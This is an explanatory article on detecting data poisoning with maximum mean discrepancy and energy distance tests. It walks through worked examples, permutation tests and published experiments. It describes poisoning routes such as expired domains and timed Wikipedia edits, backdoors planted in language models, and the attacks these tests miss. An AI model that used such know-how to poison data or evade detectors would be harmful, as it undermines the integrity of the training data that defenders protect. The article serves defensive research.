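# Detecting poisoned training data with two-sample tests: maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

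## Poisoned training data and the question a two-sample test asks

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves. A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. A defender who has data known to be clean can use such a test to compare new data with it, and treat a difference too large to attribute to chance as a warning. Researchers have tried this mainly with two measures of the distance between sets. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is computed from the average similarity between samples, and energy distance from the average straight-line distance between them.

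### How poison gets in

Modern training sets are too large for anyone to check by hand, and much of their content comes from strangers. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison them. The first targets large image collections such as LAION-400M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve different pictures. Sixty dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of that collection. The second targets sources that curators copy at predictable times, such as Wikipedia. An edit made just before the copy stays in it, even if a moderator reverts the page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They also pointed out that users could detect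 a swapped picture without a statistical test if curators published a checksum for each image, though this wouldn't work if the picture was already malicious when the curator first collected it.

What an attacker can change depends on the route. Someone who buys an expired domain controls the pictures but not the captions, while a dishonest crowd worker controls only the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus software assigns the labels. Developers of language models also buy training examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

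An attacker may need to poison very little of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Clean training afterwards does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of scraped web text, and the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed.

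### Four kinds of poison

- Label flipping: the attacker leaves the image alone and gives it a wrong label, so that a picture of a dog enters the set as "cat".
- Backdoor poisoning with wrong labels: the attacker stamps a trigger, say a small white square, on some images and relabels them as one chosen class. The model learns to link the square with the class.
- Clean-label poison: the attacker alters the image slightly and keeps the correct label. In one version, feature collision, the attacker adjusts poison images until a neural network represents them almost as it represents one particular target image, which the trained model then misclassifies.
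- Accuracy-lowering poison, which NIST calls availability poisoning: the attacker wants the model to fail across the board. In an early example, researchers padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block good messages.

These kinds of attack overlap, since flipping labels is one way to lower accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random label flipping and a white-square backdoor on small sets of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. With 20% of the digit labels flipped, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell from 90% to 83%, while that of a random forest fell by less than one percentage point. With the backdoor in 5% of the digit images, the logistic regression's accuracy on clean images did not fall, but it classified 98.6% of images with the square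 as the attacker's chosen class. Monitoring accuracy on clean images could therefore reveal the label flipping in the logistic regression but not the backdoor.

Label flipping can also plant a backdoor if the attacker chooses the labels carefully. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied such an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. Flipping 3% of the labels, without altering any training images, made the trained model classify 99.7% of triggered images from one class as another.

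If only the labels have changed, the images follow the same distribution as before, so a two-sample test on images alone has no difference to detect, however many images it uses. The tester would have to include the labels, for instance by comparing the images labelled "cat" in one set with those labelled "cat" in the other, where dogs mislabelled as cats might produce a detectable difference. Triggers and clean-label changes do alter the images, so detecting them depends on how large and how common the changes are.

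### Adversarial examples and the two comparisons

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make an already trained model err. The attacker changes neither the training data nor the model, and the harm is limited to that input. Poisoning alters the data before the model is trained on it, and the effects stay in the model. A clean-label poison image and an adversarial example can look much alike, since both are ordinary pictures with a small computed change. Partly for this reason, researchers often conflate two different uses of a two-sample test.

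Two-sample tests can check for poisoning before training by comparing a suspect training batch with a clean reference set. They can also check for adversarial examples at test time by comparing a batch of inputs to a trained model with the data that trained it. The best-known experiments made this second comparison. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used both MMD and energy distance in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, and they state that they defend against attacks at test time. *USAD* (2026) likewise compares a clean reference set with a batch of queries that may include adversarial examples.

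Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, imagine a poisoning scenario in which an AI company's competitors conspire with its hired annotators to slip malicious data into its training set. The company uses an MMD test to find out which annotators are reliable. In the experiments, however, the malicious data are adversarial examples made against trained image classifiers. The results therefore apply to poison that consists of adversarial examples, but do not directly show whether the test detects triggers, flipped labels or feature collision.

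Success in the test-time comparison may not carry over to poisoned training data. That comparison uses the training data to define what is normal, so any poison already in the data counts as normal too. Poisoned items are also usually a small share of a training set, whereas every item in the suspect batch was adversarial in the basic experiment of Grosse and colleagues. Finally, a defender at test time can apply the test to a finished model's features (the numbers its inner layers compute for an input), but a buyer of training data may have no model yet, or only one trained on the suspect data.

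### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a firm buys 10,000 labelled images to train a classifier and already has 1,000 that it trusts. A reference set of 1,000 is within the usual range. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier defences that assume 100 verified examples, 1,000, or a fifth of the training data.

The null hypothesis is that the purchase and the trusted images come from the same distribution. The alternative hypothesis is that their distributions differ in any way. The firm computes the distance between the two sets. This distance will rarely be zero even for a clean purchase, because two random samples from one source are never identical. The firm therefore needs to know how large a distance chance alone tends to produce, which it usually estimates with a permutation test, by reshuffling the pooled images many times. The p-value is the probability of a distance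 at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Before looking at the result, the firm sets a significance level, α, commonly 0.05 or 0.01. If the p-value falls below α, the firm rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm. The firm therefore accepts a false-alarm rate of α. At 0.05, about five in every 100 clean purchases will set off an alarm.

Power is the probability of an alarm when the distributions do differ. If 300 of the 10,000 images are malicious, the poison share (η) is 3%, and a power of 0.8 would mean that the test raises an alarm for eight in ten such purchases. The firm can choose α but cannot choose the power directly, because power depends on how many images each set holds, on η, and on how far the poison lies from clean images by the chosen measure. Power is therefore specific to a particular kind of difference. The same test might almost always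 catch images with a garish patch, but if it compares images without their labels, its power against pure label flipping is no better than α.

For this reason, a test that finds no difference does not prove that purchased data is clean. Gao and colleagues write that two samples are from the same distribution if the p-value is above the threshold, a common shorthand that overstates the result. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference beyond what chance could explain. Statisticians call a test consistent if its power against any real difference approaches 1 as both sets grow without limit, but this does not guarantee high power for a firm with only 1,000 trusted images.

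The p-value is also not the probability that the purchase is clean. Suppose the firm tests 100 purchases, two of them poisoned, with α at 0.05 and power at 0.8. It should expect about five alarms from the 98 clean purchases and one or two from the poisoned ones. About three in four alarms would be false, even though the test works as designed.

### What an alarm means

If the test raises an alarm, the firm learns that its 10,000 images, taken together, differ from its 1,000, but not which images are responsible. Grosse and colleagues call this the main limitation of statistical tests. Inspecting the images by eye may not identify the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data poisoned by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the samples in which the image had been altered but the label kept. The firm could instead test each annotator's share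 of the purchase separately. But the smaller samples would give each test less power, and with 20 honest annotators and α at 0.05, the firm should expect one false accusation.

The test also detects a difference without identifying its cause. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses the same null and alternative hypotheses and the same MMD to detect when malware has changed enough over time to hurt a classifier, although nobody in that setting has tampered with the training data. If the firm's supplier used a newer camera or photographed more cats, the test may raise an alarm just as it would for poison. A harmless difference like this is called a benign shift. Han and colleagues trace the problem to the reference set, because verified clean examples show only how clean data are distributed, and a defence built on them alone has to treat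 every departure as suspect.

### Where researchers disagree

Grosse and colleagues argue that malicious data must differ from clean data, so a test can detect it. They reason that if adversarial examples followed the same distribution as the training data, the model would classify them correctly. According to NIST, methods that clean poisoned training sets rely on a weaker premise, that poisoned samples typically differ from ordinary ones.

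Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner came to the opposite view of such tests in 2017, when they found that a generic MMD test usually failed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. On this view, a difference may well exist, but a careful attacker can keep it too small for the test to detect. Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure but attributed it to how earlier researchers had set up the test. They maintain that the test works with a better measure of similarity, tuned for power, and a resampling step that accounts for dependence among malicious samples.

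Others would look inside a trained model, because its features may separate poison from clean data more sharply than raw pixels do. Several established backdoor defences search these features for unusual training samples. Dey and Islam agree that the choice of features matters more than the choice of statistic, but they object to features from a model trained on the suspect labels, since that model has already been fitted to the poison. They prefer features from a public image model that was not trained on those labels.

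## How maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance tests work

The distance measure and the permutation test work the same way on raw pixels and on a model's features, because each sample is a list of numbers in both cases. To illustrate the two procedures, suppose the clean reference set is {0, 1, 2} and the suspect batch is {4, 5, 6}.

### MMD as the largest difference in averages

To tell two sets apart, one can look for a function that takes high values on one set and low values on the other, and compare the averages. MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen collection can achieve. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as

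MMD(P, Q) = sup over f of [ E f(X) − E f(Y) ]

Here X and Y are random samples from the distributions P and Q, E is the average over the distribution, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no function reaches it.

The collection of functions must be rich enough to separate any two different distributions, but it must also be limited. If the tester could use any function, one that equals 1 on every reference sample and −1 on every suspect sample would give a large gap even between two clean sets.

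Gretton and colleagues meet both needs with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two data points are. Fixing one point at z gives a function of the other point, typically a bump centred on z. Weighted sums of these functions, and the limits of such sums, make up the kernel's function space (a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"). Every function in the space has a size, called its norm, and the unit ball is the set of functions whose norm is at most 1. MMD is the largest difference in means over this ball. The norm has to be capped because multiplying a function by 1,000 also multiplies the difference by 1,000.

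The function that attains the largest difference is called the witness function, and it shows where the two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plotted one for a bell curve and a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) with the same mean and variance. The witness function was positive where the bell curve had the higher density and negative where the Laplace distribution did, at the centre and in the tails.

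### Mean embeddings and the kernel formula

A distribution's mean embedding, μ, removes the need to search through functions. It is the average of the bumps k(x, ·) over the whole distribution of x, so its value at any point is the average similarity between that point and a random sample.

For any f in the function space, E f(X) − E f(Y) equals the inner product of f with μP − μQ. An inner product with a vector of length 1 is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and it then equals the length of the other vector. So MMD is also the distance between the two mean embeddings, ‖μP − μQ‖. Multiplying out the square of that length gives a formula that contains only kernel values:

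MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. Squared MMD is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q.

The usual kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²), where the tester chooses the bandwidth σ. It equals 1 for identical points, 0.61 for points a distance σ apart and 0.01 for points 3σ apart. With σ = 3, the average similarity is 0.93 within each of the sets {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}, and 0.43 between them. Squared MMD is therefore 0.93 + 0.93 − 2 × 0.43 = 1.00.

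Those averages include each number's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Self-pairs push the result up, so that even two clean sets from one source have a positive squared MMD. The unbiased estimator leaves them out. For n reference samples x and m suspect samples y, it is

(1 / n(n−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1 / m(m−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums skip the terms with i = j. Averaged over many repeated samples, this estimate equals the true squared MMD, though a single estimate can be negative. If the two sets are of equal size, a permutation test gives the same p-value with either version, because both rank the reshuffles in the same order.

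### Choosing the bandwidth

A tiny σ makes every sample resemble only itself, and a huge σ makes all samples look alike. Gretton and colleagues note that the estimated MMD goes to zero at both extremes, and as a compromise they set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled data. The calculation above used σ = 3 because that is the median distance for its six numbers.

This median rule became the default. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) describes it as a safe choice in many circumstances, with little theory to explain why. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites an earlier finding that power stays the same for any bandwidth above the median. That can hold when the two distributions have different means, but not in general, because a test using a Gaussian kernel with a very large bandwidth detects little except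 a difference in means.

The rule is weaker at detecting small differences. The median distance between photographs reflects how much one scene differs from another, but a trigger may cover only a few pixels, and an adversarial change may shift every pixel by a barely visible amount. A bandwidth suited to differences between scenes can be far too coarse for these changes, so later researchers trained the kernel itself.

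### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

With some kernels, MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, compares only means and variances, so it cannot distinguish two distributions that share both but have different tails. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of the squared distance.

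A test with a characteristic kernel is consistent, so it will detect any fixed difference if both sets are large enough. However, no kernel can guarantee high power at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that applies to every two-sample test. Suppose someone draws a million images from the clean distribution, then sells 1,000 random picks from that million, with repeats possible. The picks come from a different distribution from the clean one, because they can only be drawn from those million images. Yet in about 61% of cases the 1,000 picks include no repeats, and they are then an ordinary clean sample. A tester can guarantee power only by assuming something about the kind of difference an attacker will introduce.

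### Energy distance is an MMD

Energy distance replaces similarity with ordinary straight-line distance. Its square is

D² = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Some authors call this expression the energy distance, and others use that name for its square root. Both give the same result in a permutation test, because taking a square root does not change which of two values is larger.

For {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}, the average distance between the sets is 4. The average distance within each set, over all nine ordered pairs, is 8/9. The squared energy distance is therefore 2 × 4 − 8/9 − 8/9 = 56/9, or about 6.2.

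Grosse and colleagues, who used both measures on adversarial examples, describe energy distance as a special case of MMD "where one does not apply any kernel". The first half of that common remark is right, but energy distance does have a kernel. Statisticians had developed energy distance and machine-learning researchers MMD, and the link between them was an open question until Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, identified it. It is the distance-induced kernel:

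k(x, y) = ½ ( |x − z| + |y − z| − |x − y| )

where z is any fixed point. Substituting this kernel into the formula for squared MMD makes every term that contains z cancel, and what remains is half of D². Squared energy distance is therefore exactly twice the squared MMD with this kernel. The cancellation also explains the remark about using no kernel, since one can get the right answer by putting negative distances straight into the MMD formula.

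The example confirms the factor of two. With z = 0 and no negative numbers, the distance-induced kernel k(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. Its average is 5/9 within {0, 1, 2}, 41/9 within {4, 5, 6}, and 1 between the sets. Squared MMD is therefore 5/9 + 41/9 − 2 = 28/9, half the energy distance of 56/9.

Because energy distance is an MMD, results about one apply to the other. The distance-induced kernel is characteristic for distributions with a finite average distance, so an energy distance test is consistent against all differences between such distributions. Sejdinovic and colleagues generalize energy distance by raising |x − y| to a power q between 0 and 2, where q = 1 gives the usual energy distance. They found that q works much like a bandwidth, with small values making the test more sensitive to fine detail and large values making it more sensitive to broad shifts. At q = 2 the measure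 depends only on the two distributions' means.

### How the two compare in practice

MMD and energy distance are measured on different scales. When Grosse and colleagues compared clean handwritten digits with digits carrying a strong adversarial perturbation, MMD rose from a clean baseline of 0.105 to 0.603, and energy distance rose from 131 to 214. MMD rose proportionally much more, but this does not make it more sensitive, because sensitivity depends on how much each measure varies by chance. Even two MMD values are not comparable if they come from different kernels. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies squared MMD by the same constant, so one should compare kernels by the power of the resulting tests.

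Energy distance has no bandwidth to set, which makes it convenient, but leaving q at 1 is a choice too. Sejdinovic and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, using artificial random numbers and no malicious data of either kind:

- When the two distributions had different means, the measures performed about equally well.
- When only the variance differed, in a single dimension, the Gaussian kernel had a major advantage. The advantage shrank as the researchers added dimensions, and in high dimensions both tests did poorly.
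- When one distribution was a bell curve and the other the same curve with a fine ripple, the two were again similar. Energy distance with q at 1/3 or below did far better than either and made almost no errors.

Neither default was the best choice for the ripple, which is probably the closest of these to poison made by slightly changing ordinary images.

The measures also differ on data with heavy tails. Energy distance requires the average distance between samples to be finite. For a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean, all three terms in the formula are infinite. A Gaussian kernel always lies between 0 and 1, so its MMD exists for every distribution, and one extreme sample has a limited effect on it. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the difference matters less for images than for raw measurements such as file sizes.

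### The permutation test, step by step

For the firm with 1,000 trusted images and 10,000 purchased ones, the permutation test has five steps:

1. Compute the distance between the trusted images and the purchased ones.
2. Pool all 11,000 images and ignore where each came from.
3. Deal them at random into a group of 1,000 and a group of 10,000, and compute the distance between these groups.
4. Repeat the third step until there are, say, 999 reshuffled distances.
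5. Count the reshuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

For any number of reshuffles B, the formula is p = (1 + count) / (1 + B), as in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022). The added 1 counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that including it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. Suppose the firm makes only 19 reshuffles and sets α at 0.01. For a clean purchase, the original distance is the largest of the 20 about one time in 20. Without the added 1, the p-value in those cases would be 0, and the firm would raise false alarms at a rate of 5% instead of 1%. With the added 1, the p-value cannot fall below 1/20, so 19 reshuffles are too few to raise an alarm at that α.

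### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The guarantee comes from exchangeability. A list of samples is exchangeable if, once we know which values are in it, they are equally likely to be in any order (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

If the trusted and purchased images are independent samples from one distribution, the pooled list of 11,000 is exchangeable, meaning that the images are equally likely to appear in any order. The actual split into trusted and purchased is then as likely as any random split, so the original distance is no more likely to rank first among the 1,000 distances than to rank 400th. It has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50, so a firm that raises an alarm when p is 0.05 or less has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

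This argument holds for any distribution shape, set size or distance measure. *DOMIC* (2026) notes that the permutation p-value is valid for any statistic. Using the median of the pooled distances as the bandwidth also keeps the test valid, because that median is the same after every reshuffle. A poor kernel therefore reduces the test's power but does not cause more false alarms.

However, exchangeability requires more than equal distributions. Suppose the supplier took ten nearly identical shots of each of 1,000 scenes. Each purchased image may, on its own, be as typical as any trusted one. But reshuffling scatters the near-copies over both groups, which makes the groups more alike than the original sets were. The original distance then looks unusually large, and the firm's false alarm rate rises above α. Later tests account for this dependence between images with another form of resampling,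 the wild bootstrap.

The theoretical distribution of the distance between two clean sets depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so the threshold can't be read from a standard table. Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that is valid for every distribution, but it is very conservative. For a Gaussian kernel, two sets of m samples each and α = 0.05, it is about 4.9/√m. A Gaussian MMD can never exceed √2, so this test can't detect any difference with fewer than 12 samples in each set. Sejdinovic and colleagues tried a similar bound for energy distance in three experiments. At a nominal rate of 5%, its false-alarm rates were between 0.02% and 0.98%, compared with 5.0% to 5.2% for thresholds set by resampling. It also detected real differences far less often than those thresholds did.

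### Computing cost

Both measures need a kernel value or a distance for every pair of samples, so doubling the data quadruples the computation. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) calls this the main disadvantage of kernel tests. The firm's 11,000 images form about 60 million pairs. The firm can compute and store the pairwise values once, because reshuffling changes only which group each pair belongs to. But it has to add up the stored values again for each reshuffle.

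*Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) reduces this computation by reshuffling whole blocks of samples. The firm could divide its images into 110 blocks of 100 and store one total for each pair of blocks. Each reshuffle would then need about 10,000 times fewer additions. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, and the paper shows that the power stays close to that of the full test.

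A tester can also skip most of the pairs. Gretton and colleagues describe an estimator that uses each sample only once, so its computing time grows in proportion to the amount of data. According to *B-tests* (2013), this version suits a tester with unlimited data and little time, while the full estimator suits one with limited data. The full estimator therefore suits a defender with 1,000 trusted images, and computing it is practical for sets of this size.

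### Three samples against three

Six numbers can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so we can check every split instead of reshuffling at random. The p-value is the share of these splits whose distance is at least as large as the original split's. The 20 splits include the original, so we don't need to add 1 to count it.

Now take a second pair of sets, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 6}, which are alike except that one contains an outlier. The average distance between them is 20/9. Within the first set it is 8/9, and within the second 24/9. Squared energy distance is 40/9 − 8/9 − 24/9 = 8/9. This table shows the squared energy distance for all 20 deals of each pool:

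| Squared energy distance | Deals of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | Deals of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | 8 | 8 |
| 16/9 | 8 | 8 |
| 24/9 | 2 | 4 |
| 56/9 | 2 | 0 |

For {0, 1, 2} against {4, 5, 6}, only two of the 20 ways to deal the six values into two sets of three reach the original value of 56/9: the original deal and the same deal with the sets swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. This is the lowest possible p-value with three samples in each set, because swapping the sets always gives the same value. A test at α = 0.05 can therefore never reject the null hypothesis, even when the sets do not overlap at all, so its power is zero. With four samples in each set there are 70 deals, and the lowest possible p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

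For {0, 1, 2} against {0, 1, 6}, every reshuffle gives a distance of at least 8/9, the original value, so the p-value is 1. The 6 is always in one group or the other, so it adds to the distance in every reshuffle just as it did in the original. Reshuffles differ only in how they divide the other five numbers, and the original grouping divided them as evenly as possible.

Making the outlier more extreme does not help the test detect it. If the 6 became 600, squared energy distance would rise from 8/9 to about 133, but it would also rise for all the other deals, and the p-value would still be 1. A Gaussian MMD with the median bandwidth would hardly change, because a point at 6 is already so far from the others that its similarity to them is close to zero.

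The same is largely true of a single bizarre image among the firm's 10,000 purchases. Ten out of eleven reshuffles would put it back in the larger group, so finding it there is no evidence of tampering. To catch it, the firm would need a method that scores each image separately.

Several outliers in the same set are harder to explain by chance. Suppose one of two large, equally sized sets contains a cluster of samples far from everything else. If the cluster has two members, half of all reshuffles will put both in the same group. If it has six, only about 3% will put them all in the same group, which is low enough to raise an alarm at the 0.05 level. A permutation test therefore responds much more to the number of unusual samples in one set than to how unusual each one is, which favours an attacker who needs only a few poisoned samples.

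## The case that malicious data must differ from clean data

A two-sample test can detect malicious data only if they follow a different distribution from clean data. Grosse and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial examples do, however the attacker makes them. They started a line of research now called statistical adversarial detection, where most researchers still use MMD, according to *USAD*. Their argument and experiments concern adversarial examples given to a trained model. They expected the same to hold for poisoned training data but left that to future work.

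### The argument by contradiction

The argument involves three distributions for each class. If the class is handwritten 3s, the real distribution covers all the 3s that people write. The learned distribution is the classifier's approximation of the real one, and it is imperfect because the training set is finite. The adversarial distribution covers altered 3s that the classifier mistakes for other digits.

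An altered 3 is still a 3, so Grosse and colleagues consider the adversarial distribution consistent with the real one. But they argue that it must differ from the distribution the classifier learned, because otherwise the classifier would label the altered 3s correctly. Given enough samples, a consistent test should therefore detect adversarial examples. They add that, in theory, no attacker can mislead such a test. The remaining question for experiments was whether a small batch is enough.

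At most, the argument establishes that adversarial examples differ from the distribution the classifier learned. This does not guarantee that they differ from the training data, which the test compares them with and which Grosse and colleagues themselves describe as samples from the real distribution.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of ordinary digits but on every digit in a suspect batch. If the batch followed the ordinary distribution, the classifier would err on only about 1% of it, so the two distributions must differ. The difference is large, because misclassified images make up 1% of one distribution and all of the other. But a tester needs the classifier and the correct labels to see this difference directly. An MMD test on raw pixels uses neither, and it may miss the difference because a misclassified image can be almost identical, pixel by pixel, to one that the classifier gets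 right.

Such a difference does not prove tampering either. The decision tree that Grosse and colleagues trained on handwritten digits classified only 67.4% of ordinary digits correctly, so anyone could assemble a batch of 50 unaltered digits that the tree misclassifies.

### Errors inside and outside the clean data

Even a nearly perfect classifier can err on points that its training distribution could have produced. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search that stayed on the sphere, where every point is equally likely, found some. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from a random point, whereas the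 closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that on this dataset no characteristic of an adversarial example could reveal tampering. That is true of a single point, but a batch of such points would still differ from a random sample, because they would all come from a region that covers less than a ten-millionth of the sphere.

Results for spheres may not carry over to images. On the spheres, geometry forces any network with a small but appreciable error rate to have errors near most points. Gilmer and colleagues found no such constraint for handwritten digits. For a standard network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. But they could construct a set that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit.

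In practice, the usual attacks on images produce images that clean data would not contain. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, known as the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, attacked classifiers of printed letters and handwritten characters, and found that the altered images left this region almost at right angles. In the handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every clean image, so an attack that changes them creates an image with zero probability under the clean distribution. When the researchers forced the attack to stay on the manifold, they still found adversarial examples, though with more difficulty, including one that removed the tail of a handwritten 8. They regard these cases as ordinary failures to generalize.

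*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a reason why attacks so easily produce images unlike natural ones. By one measure, the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary along about 10 dimensions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. An attacker who only needs to fool the network therefore has far more images to choose from outside the natural ones than among them.

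This evidence supports Grosse and colleagues' conclusion about common image attacks, which Gao and colleagues later also reached with a better test. But the evidence shows only a tendency of those attacks, which an attacker can avoid.

### Poison that the model classifies correctly

Both versions of the argument rely on the model misclassifying the malicious samples, but poisoning does not require this. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues added one correctly labelled feature-collision image to about 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, and retrained the last layer of a network on them. They repeated this for 1,099 target photographs, and the retrained network misclassified the target every time. Its overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of only 0.2%.

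A network that had never trained on the poison image would misclassify it, because the image's features resemble those of the target. Training on the image should teach the network to classify it correctly. A defender could therefore use a model's errors as evidence against such images only with a trustworthy model that had not trained on them.

Backdoor poison can look even more ordinary. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in the ImageNet image collection without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. Hats already appear in ImageNet, so the attack only made them more common among the cats. A sensitive test might detect the extra hats, but it could not distinguish them from a harmless change in the data.

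Khaddaj and colleagues also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data. In this case, a two-sample test has no poisoned data to detect. They conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

An attacker who controls the training process can also do damage without changing the data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that changing only the order of the training examples could stop a model from learning or even plant a backdoor. MMD and energy distance ignore order, so neither would change.

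The closest successor to the 2017 argument for poisoning itself is a theorem that Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. It states that a clean dataset and an effectively poisoned one cannot be independent draws from the same distribution. But they acknowledge that the two could still be identically distributed, since the inputs on which the poison takes effect might have zero probability under both distributions, in which case MMD would be zero. The theorem therefore supports their own test, which looks for a failure of exchangeability, and guarantees only that this test does better than guessing.

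### What the 2017 experiments measured

Grosse and colleagues used three datasets:

- MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels.
- DREBIN, a set of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malware. The researchers described each app by 955 yes-or-no features.
- MicroRNA, a set of 3,966 blood serum samples, of which 1,280 came from patients with breast cancer. The researchers used five measurements per sample.

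The adversarial examples came from four attacks. The fast gradient sign method shifts every feature by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. The saliency-map attack changes only the most influential features, about 20 pixels per digit. A third attack targets support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, and pushes each sample straight towards that boundary. The decision-tree attack finds the nearest branch that gives a different answer and changes the feature that leads there, on average one pixel per digit.

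Before running any test, the researchers measured how far sets of 1,000 altered digits lay from the training data. They also measured clean digits and digits with harmless changes for comparison.

| Digits compared with the training data | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| Gradient attack, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
| Gradient attack, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
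| Support-vector attack | 0.524 | 186.32 |
| Saliency-map attack | 0.14 | 137.63 |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.1 | 130.71 |
| Mirrored | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Subsampled | 2.159 | 102.7 |
| Blurred | 1.021 | 128.52 |

Attacks that shift every pixel produced large distances. The one-pixel attack on the decision tree left both measures slightly below the clean baseline, even though it causes misclassifications. Blurring raised MMD more than the strongest attack did, so a large distance alone does not show that data is malicious. According to the paper's text, blurring significantly increased only the energy distance, but in the paper's table MMD rose almost tenfold and energy distance fell slightly.

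### How many samples the test needed

Grosse and colleagues drew equal numbers of clean and adversarial samples and computed MMD with a Gaussian kernel. They set the threshold with 10,000 resamplings at a significance level of 0.05, and repeated each test 200 times with new samples. They counted an attack as "confidently detected" only if all 200 tests raised an alarm, which means the test's power against such an attack was very probably above 98%. About 95% of clean batches passed, as expected at that significance level.

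This table gives the smallest batch that met the standard:

| Dataset | Gradient | Saliency-map | Support-vector | Decision-tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | More than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

Fifty samples were usually enough to detect an attack, and sometimes ten were. As the distances had suggested, the exception was the decision-tree attack on MNIST, which the test did not reliably detect even with 500 samples.

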